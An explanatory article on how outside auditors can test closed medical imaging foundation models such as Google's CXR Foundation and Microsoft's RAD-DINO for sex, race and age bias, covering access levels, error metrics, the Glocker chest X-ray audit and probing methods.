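# Auditing closed medical foundation models for demographic bias: what outsiders can and cannot establish

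## What is withheld, and what can an outside auditor still observe?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on a broad body of data and that other people then adapt to many tasks. In medicine the data may be X-rays, microscope slides, photographs of skin or health records, and the tasks range from spotting fluid around a lung to forecasting a hospital admission. Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* that a hospital that starts from such a model needs less labelled data than one that trains its own from scratch, which is much of the appeal. But reusing one model also means that its faults can turn up in many products.

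A medical model is demographically biased if it gives worse results for patients of a particular sex, race or age, or if its diagnoses rest on such an attribute without medical reason. Neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest radiograph, which radiologists do not appear able to do. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) worry that a diagnostic model could exploit the same information. A bias audit is a structured test for such problems. Developers can audit their own models with full access, while outsiders (academics, hospitals, regulators, journalists) can usually examine only what the developer chooses to expose.

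### From radiograph to diagnosis

When a system checks a patient's chest radiograph for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, it first passes the image through an encoder. This neural network turns the grid of pixels into a list of numbers called an embedding, whose entries are features. Microsoft's RAD-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays, condenses an image into 768 numbers. Google's CXR Foundation, also an encoder for chest X-rays, returns 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 24,576 in all. The features carry no labels, so nobody can find the entry for "fluid" or "female" by reading the list.

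A much smaller component, the head, converts the embedding into a diagnosis. In its simplest form the head multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. With z for the embedding, w for the weights and b for the constant, the score is

s = σ(w · z + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Suppose the embedding had only three features, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the head had weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, which gives a score of about 0.65. The system reports a finding when the score is above a cut-off called the threshold, so it would report an effusion for this patient at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. A shared threshold is one cut-off used for all patient groups.

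Different organisations often train the encoder and the head. The encoder's developer carries out pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Microsoft pretrained RAD-DINO by self-supervision, which needs no diagnostic labels, whereas Google used labels that marked each image as normal or abnormal, together with the radiologists' written reports. A hospital or company then adapts the encoder to a task. It can freeze the encoder's weights (the numerical parameters set in pretraining) and train only a head on its own labelled images, which requires only embeddings from the encoder. It can also fine-tune the encoder, which changes those weights too, so the same radiograph produces a different embedding afterwards. This requires access to the weights, or a service that updates them on the user's behalf.

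### How auditors score a diagnosis

Once a threshold is set, each patient is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. The invented counts below use the same threshold for two groups of 500 patients, each including 100 with an effusion.

| Group | Effusion, reported | Effusion, missed | No effusion, reported anyway | No effusion, none reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 80 | 320 |
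| B | 72 | 28 | 48 | 352 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with an effusion whom the system flags. It is 0.80 in group A (80 of 100) and 0.72 in group B (72 of 100). The false positive rate is the share of patients without an effusion whom the system flags. It is 0.20 in group A (80 of 400) and 0.12 in group B (48 of 400). Youden's J is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is 0.60 in both groups. An auditor who looked only at J would see no gap between the groups, although the system misses 20 effusions in group A and 28 in group B.

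The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose three patients with an effusion score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without score 0.5 and 0.2. The patient with the effusion scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC cannot be calculated from the four counts in the table alone, because it depends on the individual scores.

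Real models behave much like the invented one. Glocker and colleagues trained a network on CheXpert, a public American collection of chest radiographs, and set the threshold so that the false positive rate for pleural effusion was 0.20 across all patients. AUROC was 0.86 for both White and Black patients, but sensitivity was 0.77 and 0.71 respectively, and the false positive rates were 0.21 and 0.16. The choice of label also matters, because many chest X-ray models also predict "no finding", and a false positive on that label means that a sick patient has been classified as healthy.

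### Two kinds of secrecy

People call a model closed for two reasons. The developer may withhold the weights, so outsiders cannot run the model on their own machines, inspect it or fine-tune it. Or the developer may not disclose whose images the model was pretrained on, with what labels and by what procedure. People often discuss the two together, but a developer can release either the weights or the pretraining details and withhold the other.

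RAD-DINO is close to fully open. Anyone can download the weights, and Microsoft's model card (the developer's summary sheet for a model) lists the five public training datasets, which total 882,775 images, and links to a list of the image files. However, training started from an existing general-purpose encoder, DINOv2, and the card does not describe that encoder's training data. An inventory compiled by Queiroz and colleagues lists race for only two of the five datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and age and sex for the other three, so about a third of the images come from collections in which an auditor could not count patients by race. Microsoft also warns that the published RAD-DINO paper describes a different version, trained partly on private data, so findings about one version may not hold for the other.

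The current version of Google's CXR Foundation, now listed as a legacy model, has open weights that can still be downloaded, but only one of its three chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR, is public. Of the two private datasets, one comes from an academic medical centre in Illinois and the other from five hospitals in India. The model card gives their sizes but no breakdown by sex, race or age. The sizes are also hard to reconcile, because the card puts the training set at 821,544 radiographs in one place, while its dataset entries add up to 893,588. For MedSigLIP, a newer Google encoder, disclosure varies by image type. The only chest X-ray collection Google names for it is MIMIC-CXR, whose demographics researchers can study, but for skin, eye and tissue images its card also lists private datasets without giving their sizes or demographics.

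Epic, the American health-records company, offers the reverse case. Its model works on sequences of medical events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, rather than images. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the pretraining in detail: 118 million patients, 115 billion events from January 2012 to April 2025, the network design, and the computing power used for each of three model sizes. The paper calls the models Comet, but Epic now uses the name Curiosity. The records come from Cosmos, a pool of data contributed by health systems, and Epic restricts both the data and the applications built on them to contributors. According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, researchers need an affiliation with a participating organisation and its approval, and cannot buy access. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare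 AI* announces access to the model for that same research community, so outsiders can read how Epic trained the model but cannot test it.

The best-documented medical case of a developer withholding both a model's weights and details of its training data is CXR Foundation. Until November 2024, researchers could reach it only through an interface on Google's servers. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) audited it in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* using its embeddings, but had too little detail about the training data to trace the origin of what they found. Thelin and Kirmizibayrak (2024) report in *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models* that Google then released the weights, partly because many users had datasets that could not leave their institutions. The same restriction can hinder audits of models kept on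 a developer's servers, since a hospital with ideal test patients may not have permission to send their images.

If a developer does not disclose its pretraining data, an auditor also cannot tell whether a test is fair, because the model may have been trained on the test images and do unusually well on them. Auditors need radiographs with recorded diagnoses and demographics, and the obvious sources are MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, both of which were used to pretrain RAD-DINO. To avoid this problem, Google advises developers in its MedSigLIP model card to validate on data that are not publicly available.

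### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, provide the usual terms for an auditor's access. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some of its activations. White-box access is full access to the trained model, including its weights and the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers background information such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. The extent of this access varies widely, and a model card is a weak form of it. The terms are not quite standard, and Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "white-box" more broadly, to include the training procedure and source code.

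Output-only access, in which a system returns a diagnosis or a score, is black-box. Scores are the product's ordinary output, like the ratings a hiring algorithm gives applicants, which Cen and Alur also count as black-box. Embedding access fits best under grey-box, though this is debatable because an embedding is the only thing CXR Foundation returns and is in that sense its final output. In a working diagnostic system, however, the embedding is an intermediate step between the image and the answer, and an auditor who can see it can run tests that the answer alone does not allow. The main test is the probe, a simple classifier that the auditor trains to predict sex, race or age from embeddings.

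The table below applies these levels to bias tests on a diagnostic model. Every test in the first six rows also requires patients whose demographics the auditor knows, and those that measure diagnostic accuracy also require reliable diagnoses.

| Bias test | Output-only (black-box) | Embeddings (grey-box) | White-box | Outside-the-box alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare sensitivity and false positive rate between groups | Yes | For heads the auditor trains | Yes | No |
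| Compare AUROC between groups, or move the threshold | Only if the system returns scores | For heads the auditor trains | Yes | No |
| Alter an image and see what changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probe for sex, race or age | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remove attribute information from the embedding and re-test the diagnosis | No | For heads the auditor trains | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune the encoder and compare gaps before and after | No | No | Yes | No |
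| Count patient groups in the pretraining data | No | No | No | If the records include the attribute |
| Repeat pretraining on altered data | No | No | No | With the data, code and enough computing power |

Access to embeddings and access to outputs alone allow different tests. An auditor with embeddings builds a head on top of them and tests the combination, which may differ from the product a hospital bought. With output-only access, the auditor tests the product itself but cannot see how it reaches its answers. Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should have. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for rigorous audits, while Cen and Alur defend it as the minimum every auditor should get.

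### Four claims an audit can make

Audit reports tend to use "bias" for several different findings. The weakest is that the model encodes a demographic attribute. To test for this, an auditor trains a probe on some patients' embeddings and checks whether it predicts the attribute for other patients better than chance. If it does, the embeddings contain information about the attribute, but this doesn't establish whether any diagnosis uses that information.

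The further claim, dependence, concerns how the head uses the embeddings. Suppose an embedding has two features, whose difference encodes sex and whose sum encodes disease. One patient has features 3 and 1, and another has 1 and 3. A probe that subtracts the second feature from the first gets 2 and −2, which separates the two patients. A head that adds the features gets 4 for both, so it gives them the same score. Glocker and colleagues, in their paper on algorithmic encoding, accordingly treat a successful probe as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses the attribute. To show dependence, an auditor has to remove or change the information about the attribute while keeping the signs of disease intact, and find that the predictions change.

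Unequal results are a separate matter, and showing them requires comparing error rates between groups, with enough patients in each to rule out chance. Error rates can differ even when predictions don't depend on the attribute. For example, if one group's patients tend to arrive with earlier, fainter disease, a head that ignores the attribute completely will still miss more of their cases. Equal error rates don't rule out bias either. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its reasoning.

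The most ambitious claim is that pretraining caused the inequality. The inequality could also come from the images and labels used to train the head, the choice of threshold, or the mix of patients in the test set. To isolate the effect of pretraining, an auditor would have to vary it while holding the rest constant. Reading the training data would help but would not be enough, because, as Cen and Alur note, the same data can yield models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on other training choices. An outsider who has neither the data nor the means to repeat the training can compare the closed encoder with others, but those usually differ from it in design, training method and data all at once.

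## What did the audit of Google's closed chest X-ray model find?

Google introduced CXR Foundation in July 2022 so that developers could build chest X-ray classifiers from few labelled images. According to Google Research's announcement, *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development*, the model required up to 600 times fewer labelled images than encoders pretrained only on non-medical images. Glocker and colleagues posted the first version of their audit that September, and *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the final version a year later. Their audit is the standard example of auditing a model through access to its embeddings.

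### What the auditors had to work with

According to Google's outline of the training, the encoder learned first from natural photographs and then from more than 800,000 chest radiographs, over 700,000 of them from India and the rest from the United States. The second stage used supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of images with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. The only labels were "normal" and "abnormal". *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset* (Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues, 2023) gave the exact number of radiographs as 821,544 and warned that the model might not work as well for patients from other countries. Researchers who wanted embeddings for their own images had to apply through an online form.

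Glocker and colleagues used 127,118 CheXpert radiographs, taken from 42,884 people between 2002 and 2017. They trained heads on 76,205 of the images, used 12,673 to choose between versions of each head, and kept 38,240 for testing. White patients accounted for 78% of the images, Asian patients for 15% and Black patients for 7%. Black patients were also younger than White patients (56 on average, against 64), and 33% of their images had a pleural effusion label, against 41% of White patients' images. To avoid mistaking such differences for faults in the model, the auditors resampled the test set, drawing images at random and allowing repeats, so that the groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease.

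As a baseline for Google's encoder, the auditors used the CheXpert network from their earlier paper on algorithmic encoding. That network, a widely used design called DenseNet-121, was also pretrained on natural photographs, but the auditors had then trained all of its weights on the CheXpert training images.

### Sex and race in the features

An embedding has too many features to compare one by one, so the auditors condensed them with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is called a mode, and every image gets one number per mode. The first few modes of a disease-detection model should mostly separate sick patients from healthy ones. If they also separate men from women, then sex and disease overlap in the model's features.

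To check for this, the auditors used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of a number in two groups. For any value x, let F_A(x) be the share of group A at or below x, and F_B(x) the same for group B. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_A(x) − F_B(x)|.

If 60% of men and 45% of women fall below some value on a mode, and the gap is no larger at any other value, D is 0.15. The test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups did not really differ.

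In both models, the first three modes all separated images labelled "no finding" from images with pleural effusion. On each of these modes, the auditors compared men with women, White with Asian patients, Asian with Black patients, and Black with White patients, making 12 comparisons per model. After correction for multiple testing, 10 of the 12 showed a significant difference in Google's encoder and 4 of the 12 in the baseline. Men and women differed on all three modes in Google's encoder but on none in the baseline, where all four differences were between racial groups. The auditors repeated the analysis with one image per patient, in case patients with many images had distorted it, and reached the same conclusions.

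These counts show how often the groups differed, but not by how much. The auditors used 1,000 images from each racial group, and at that sample size even a D of about 0.06 is significant before the correction. They published the p-values but not the values of D. Google's encoder therefore mixed sex and race with disease in more of its main modes, but the counts don't establish that it encoded them two and a half times as strongly. A probe would measure that strength more directly.

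The auditors also argued that Google's features contained more information unrelated to disease than the baseline's, because the first three modes covered 37% of the variation in Google's features and 53% in the baseline's. In their table, those totals include the fourth mode. With three modes, the figures are about 33% and 48%, so Google's is still lower. This difference is unsurprising, because the baseline was trained only to predict CheXpert's disease labels, whereas a general-purpose encoder has to keep information that other tasks might need.

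### Unequal diagnoses

To test whether any group got worse diagnoses, the auditors trained three heads on Google's embeddings. One was linear, and the other two were small neural networks with three and five hidden layers. Each head predicted several findings, and for each finding the auditors set one threshold that gave a false positive rate of 0.20 across all patients. They then calculated Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false positive rate) for five overlapping groups of patients (White, Asian, Black, female and male).

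The audit's headline results are that J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion than the same model's average over the five groups. The trade publication AuntMinnie, in *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias*, reported these figures as drops against the baseline model, which is a different comparison. The figures are relative differences, not percentage points. With the linear head, for example, J on pleural effusion was 0.44 for Black patients and 0.498 on average, a difference of 0.058, or 11.6% of the average. The table below, calculated from the published group results, gives the same breakdown for each model.

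| Finding and group | Model | J for the group | Average J | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", women | Baseline | 0.58 | 0.598 | −0.018 | −3.0% |
| | Google, linear head | 0.55 | 0.590 | −0.040 | −6.8% |
| | Google, three hidden layers | 0.54 | 0.586 | −0.046 | −7.8% |
| | Google, five hidden layers | 0.53 | 0.572 | −0.042 | −7.3% |
| Pleural effusion, Black patients | Baseline | 0.54 | 0.566 | −0.026 | −4.6% |
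| | Google, linear head | 0.44 | 0.498 | −0.058 | −11.6% |
| | Google, three hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.504 | −0.054 | −10.7% |
| | Google, five hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.506 | −0.056 | −11.1% |

The baseline disadvantaged the same groups, but by about half as much. All three heads gave similar results, so the gaps do not seem to come from a head that was too simple to use the features well.

For pleural effusion, the lower J reflects more missed cases. Out of 100 Black patients with an effusion, the baseline missed 28 and Google's encoder with the linear head missed 38. Out of 100 White patients with an effusion, the baseline missed 22 and Google's encoder missed 27. Switching to Google's encoder therefore increased missed effusions in both groups, and the increase was about twice as large for Black patients.

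The result for women is less alarming, because low sensitivity on "no finding" means false alarms rather than missed disease. The linear head correctly identified 76 of every 100 healthy women, compared with 78 for the baseline, while both identified 82 of every 100 healthy men. The linear head also wrongly cleared 21 of every 100 sick women, compared with 20 for the baseline. Most of the gap between women and men therefore comes from healthy women being flagged as possibly ill, not from the underdiagnosis that the auditors warn about in their discussion. The AUROC gap between men and women was 0.02 for the baseline and all three Google heads, so the extra disadvantage for women appears only at the chosen threshold. For pleural effusion, the AUROC gap between White and Black patients grew from 0.02 to 0.03.

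The auditors tested two other findings, and neither showed the same racial pattern. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), J was much lower with Google's encoder than with the baseline in every group, at 0.43 to 0.48 against 0.56 to 0.58, but it differed little between groups. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), J was lowest for White patients. With the linear head it was 0.44, almost 10% below average, while Black patients had the highest J, at 0.53. The shortfall for White patients shrank to 3% or 4% with the other two heads, so it is less consistent than the shortfall for Black patients on effusion. Still, the audit does not show that Google's encoder performs worse for Black patients in general.

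The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The test set contains 897 images of Black patients with an effusion. Even if each image came from a different patient, the 95% interval for a sensitivity of 0.62 would run from about 0.59 to 0.65, but the paper gives 0.61 to 0.63. The likely reason is that the resampling repeats images from small groups, and the repeats are then counted as new images. The effusion gap between Black and White patients is large enough to remain clear with wider intervals, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are not.

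### Why the comparison does not isolate pretraining

It is tempting to conclude that Google's pretraining made the diagnoses less fair. But the two models differed in at least five ways:

- **Freezing.** The baseline's encoder could adjust to the diagnostic task, but Google's could not. If a frozen encoder has discarded the faint signs of a small effusion, no head can recover them.
- **Pretraining data.** Only Google's encoder had learned from hundreds of thousands of Indian radiographs.
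- **Training objective.** Google's encoder had learned to tell normal images from abnormal ones, which gives it little reason to keep one disease apart from another. That could help explain the poor results on cardiomegaly in every group.
- **Familiarity with the dataset.** The baseline's encoder had trained on images from the same collection as the test set, so it could adapt to that collection's scanners, patients and labelling habits. In the Google models, only the heads had that chance.
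- **Design.** Google used a different network, EfficientNet-L2.

Any of these could lower accuracy, and a generally weaker model may lose most on the group whose effusions are hardest to see.

Even with access only to embeddings, the auditors could have separated some of the possible causes. They could have frozen a DenseNet-121 pretrained only on natural photographs and trained the same three heads on its features. If Black patients had fared as badly with that encoder, freezing would have been the better explanation. Otherwise, the case against Google's encoder would have been stronger, though not the case against its training data in particular. The auditors could not fine-tune Google's encoder on CheXpert to see whether the gaps shrank, because they did not have the weights.

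Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the encoder may partly explain the differences in both overall and subgroup performance. They could not trace the origin of the bias, but they suggest that the large share of Indian images may have contributed to the racial differences. They add that separating the causes may require controlled simulations that introduce one type of bias at a time. The share of Indian images would not by itself explain why the model performed worse for women. It also doesn't account for the order of the racial groups on effusion, since the baseline model already performed best for Asian patients and worst for Black patients. They are inconsistent about whether fine-tuning would help, writing that unfreezing an encoder could override its biases and, a few sentences later, that fine-tuning is unlikely to remove them.

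### How far "may be unsafe" follows

The audit concludes that the model "may be unsafe for clinical applications" because its use could amplify health disparities. This warning is fair for the use that the auditors tested. A hospital choosing between the two approaches, with tens of thousands of labelled images like CheXpert's, would have had good reason to prefer the baseline, which had a higher AUROC in every group on all four findings and smaller gaps on effusion.

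The conclusion is weaker when applied to the encoder itself. The auditors built the heads and set the thresholds themselves, so they did not examine any product in clinical use. Google had also promoted the model for cases with few labels. The original paper reported an AUROC of 0.95 for tuberculosis from heads trained on 45 radiographs. It also reported that, when only 528 radiographs were available, a frozen encoder predicted COVID-19 outcomes better than a fine-tuned one. The auditors trained on 76,205 radiographs. With 45, a network trained end to end might do badly for every group, and might do worst for the smallest. The audit did not test that case, so it does not show whether a clinic with little data would treat its patients more fairly by avoiding Google's encoder.

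The auditors' other argument, which concerns access, doesn't depend on the size of any gap. Google had used CheXpert to test how well the encoder generalised, yet outsiders found problems on the same dataset. Users who know less about the pretraining are less able to find them. In the Radiological Society of North America's news release *AI Chest X-Ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias*, Glocker says that such models "need to be fully accessible and transparent" if they are to inform clinical decisions.

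### Google's position and the release of the weights

The journal version of the audit appeared with a commentary by Czum and Parr in the same issue. Google does not appear to have published a direct reply. The closest thing to one is *An intentional approach to managing bias in embedding models* (Kiraly, Park and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by a group that included Google researchers. Its abstract does not mention the audit. The group argues that general-purpose embeddings should ideally keep as much information as the original images, including information about sensitive attributes. They say that trying to remove information about those attributes creates a "veneer of technical neutrality", while the finished system may still be biased or perform poorly. They recommend that developers instead evaluate the diagnostic model built on the embeddings, with patients who represent the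 population it will serve.

This is a reasonable response to the first half of the audit, since age and sex can be medically relevant and finding them in the features does not prove a fault. But it does not address the second half, in which the auditors did what the position paper recommends. They built diagnostic models for a specific set of patients, evaluated the models by group and found that they missed effusions more often in one group.

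Google released weights for CXR Foundation on 25 November 2024, 14 months after the audit appeared in the journal. According to Google's *CXR Foundation model card*, anyone who accepts the terms of use can download them immediately, and Thelin and Kirmizibayrak listed fine-tuning among the permitted uses. This removed the auditors' main practical obstacle, but the weights are for a different model from the one they audited. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (Kiraly, Baur and colleagues, 2024) describes CXR Foundation as a set of three models. One is an encoder trained by supervised contrastive learning, which matches the audited model and remains for "legacy support and comparison purposes". The other two also learned from radiologists' reports and produced more accurate classifiers in Google's tests. The model card for the download, version 2.0.0, lists only embeddings from these newer models.

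The training data changed too. Images from India made up the great majority of the original encoder's training data, but they make up just over half of the images in the current card's dataset entries, which also include MIMIC-CXR. The card gives two conflicting totals. The lower one matches the total that Sellergren and colleagues gave for version 1, so Google may have carried it over. An auditor who fine-tunes the downloadable model today can learn whether its gaps shrink, but the result would not settle what caused the gaps in 2022.

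### A comparison with other encoders

*Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, a 2025 conference abstract by Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, compared Google's encoder, CXR Foundation, with Microsoft's RAD-DINO and with DINOv2, the general-purpose encoder from which RAD-DINO started. The team trained classifiers on features from each encoder, and a conventional supervised network for comparison. They used 243,331 frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, 70% of them for training. All four models reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90 on "no finding".

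They measured fairness by the difference in false positive rates between groups. For this label, a false positive is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy. The gap between Black and White patients was 0.071 for the supervised network, 0.085 for RAD-DINO and 0.066 for CXR Foundation. The supervised network's 95% interval, 0.055 to 0.088, includes both of the other values. DINOv2's gaps were similar to or somewhat larger than those of the medical encoders. Gaps between women and men were only 0.015 to 0.020 across the models. On this evidence, Google's encoder was no less fair than an ordinary supervised network, whereas Glocker and colleagues had found larger gaps with it than with their baseline.

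The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Glocker and colleagues' main racial result concerns missed effusions. On "no finding", their false positive rates for Black and White patients were within 0.01 of each other with every Google head. They had also balanced their test set by age and disease frequency, which the abstract by Khosravi and colleagues doesn't mention doing. If Black patients in MIMIC-CXR are younger, as they are in CheXpert, age could explain part of the racial gap found in that dataset.

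Khosravi and colleagues also changed the labels while keeping the images and encoders the same. The standard labels come from software that applies fixed rules to radiologists' reports. When a large language model extracted the labels instead, the racial gap shrank by 24% for the supervised network, 19% for RAD-DINO and 18% for CXR Foundation, and the age gaps shrank by 35% to 46%. Some of an encoder's apparent bias can therefore come from the labels. The abstract doesn't separate the labels' effect on training from their effect on scoring, so the new labels may have made the classifiers fairer or only made the measurement of their bias more accurate.

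Prior exposure to the data is a problem here too, but this time it may favour Google. The current version of CXR Foundation was pretrained on 243,324 MIMIC-CXR images, seven fewer than this study used. The abstract does not specify which version the study tested. If it was the current one, its pretraining data probably included most of the test images.

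## How is demographic encoding measured without the weights?

Much of the concern about race in medical images goes back to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans. On chest radiographs from three American collections, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 for patients from the collection they had trained on, and at least 0.91 for patients from the other two. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans and mammograms, and even from radiographs filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were looking at an X-ray.

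Those networks detected race because the researchers trained them to. An auditor of a closed encoder uses a probe to test whether its embeddings contain information about a patient's race, sex or age, even though the model was built for other purposes.

### Training a probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor sends radiographs to the encoder and stores each embedding with the patient's recorded sex, race and age. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 frontal radiographs of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR.
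2. The auditor divides the patients, rather than the images, into training, validation and test sets. Most collections hold several images per person. If one person's images fell into both the training and test sets, the probe could score well by recognising individuals.
3. The auditor rescales the features and fits a logistic regression that predicts the attribute for the training patients.
4. The auditor applies the fitted probe to the test patients and calculates its AUROC.

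The probe has the same form as a simple diagnostic head. For image i with embedding z_i, the estimated probability that the patient belongs to the group is

p_i = σ(v · z_i + c).

Fitting means choosing the weights v and the constant c that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ [a_i log p_i + (1 − a_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖v‖²,

where n is the number of training images and a_i is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The first part penalises confident mistakes. If the patient is a member, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The second part penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training patients, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

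AUROC is a better summary than accuracy because the groups differ much in size. In a collection where 78% of images come from White patients, a probe that always predicted "White" would be 78% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5. When there are more than two groups, auditors usually calculate an AUROC for each group against all the others and average the results.

Kim and colleagues probed six encoders in this way. Sex had an AUROC of 0.94. For Black against White patients, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 and averaged 0.83. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, probed three encoders with 15,000 CheXpert patients, after averaging the embeddings of each patient's images:

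| Encoder | Pretraining images | Sex | Age group | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images with text | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest radiographs | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Encoders for other kinds of medical images give similar results. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.878 for predicting race, and *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports demographic information in the frozen features of networks for eye and skin images.

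### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe, such as logistic regression, can only use a weighted sum of the features. If two features have the same sign in every woman and opposite signs in every man, no weighted sum of them can separate the groups, but a small neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), can. A linear probe therefore measures information that a simple diagnostic head could also use, while an MLP probe measures what a more complex head could use.

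Linear and MLP probes often perform similarly. In a second set of probes, Askari and Golnari predicted race from RAD-DINO with an AUROC of 0.802 using a linear probe and 0.804 using an MLP. With BiomedCLIP, the MLP did slightly worse than the linear probe on race (0.683 against 0.704) but clearly better on age (0.820 against 0.746).

A flexible probe can score well by memorising its training examples, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed on a language model in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the model's internal representation, then trained the same probes to predict a tag assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. Since the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only learn them by memorising words. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, while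 an MLP was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the MLP, so the MLP's good score on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about the language model.

Selectivity is an imperfect correction, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a control task is a pure memoriser, so the control hardly resembles the task it is supposed to calibrate. The control also doesn't transfer directly to patients. It relies on the same words appearing in both the training and test sets, whereas a proper split puts each patient in only one, so memorising a random label for each training patient doesn't help on the test set.

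### Probing compared with looking for group shifts

The audit of Google's encoder used principal component analysis instead of probes. It can reveal an overlap between an attribute and disease, which a probe's AUROC does not show, but it can miss information entirely. Suppose disease spreads patients over 100 units in one direction, while sex shifts them by 2 units in another. With hundreds of features, the sex direction might be only the fiftieth component, even if it separated men from women perfectly. An auditor who looked only at the first few components would see no difference between the sexes, but a probe would detect it easily.

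AUROC also makes the size of a shift easier to interpret. A single feature with a D of 0.06, close to the smallest shift the Google audit could detect, would predict the group with an AUROC of only about 0.53 or 0.54.

### What counts as a high score

An AUROC of 0.78 for race is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest control is to shuffle the attribute labels among patients and retrain the probe. The AUROC should then be close to 0.5. If it is reliably higher, the procedure is flawed, for example because the same patients appear in both the training and test sets.

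Another control is an untrained encoder with random weights. Its features still reflect crude properties of the image, such as brightness, which may be enough to predict race better than chance. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites earlier work that identified race from counts of grey levels alone. The difference between the trained and untrained encoders shows what pretraining added. For a closed model, this control is possible only if the developer has published the network's design.

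Comparing a medical encoder with a general-purpose one shows whether medical pretraining made a difference. Askari and Golnari found that it made little. The general-purpose encoder DINOv2 reached 0.76 for race, only 0.02 below RAD-DINO, even though RAD-DINO was pretrained on CheXpert, the collection used for the test. BiomedCLIP, which was trained on medical images, scored lower than DINOv2. Four of the six encoders that Kim and colleagues probed were trained only on natural images. An auditor who finds that a closed medical encoder encodes race therefore cannot assume that the developer's medical data is the cause.

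A network trained directly on the attribute gives an approximate ceiling on how well a probe can do. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* uses both a floor and a ceiling for age. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age gave 6.4. Probes on three frozen disease-detection networks had errors of 11.3 to 11.9 years, about a quarter to a third of the way from floor to ceiling. For race on CheXpert, Gichoya and colleagues' directly trained network reached an AUC of 0.98, which puts RAD-DINO's 0.78 a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling.

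### A frozen model against three radiologists

Human readers provide another comparison. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from MIMIC-CXR radiographs and their reports without diagnostic labels. They picked 480 MIMIC-CXR radiographs with equal numbers from each sex, age and racial group, and trained a logistic regression on the model's frozen features. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of chest imaging experience, judged the same images.

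The probe's AUROC was 0.92 for female sex, 0.94 for ages 18 to 40, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for Black women. The radiologists were fairly good at recognising sex, much worse at age and barely better than chance at race.

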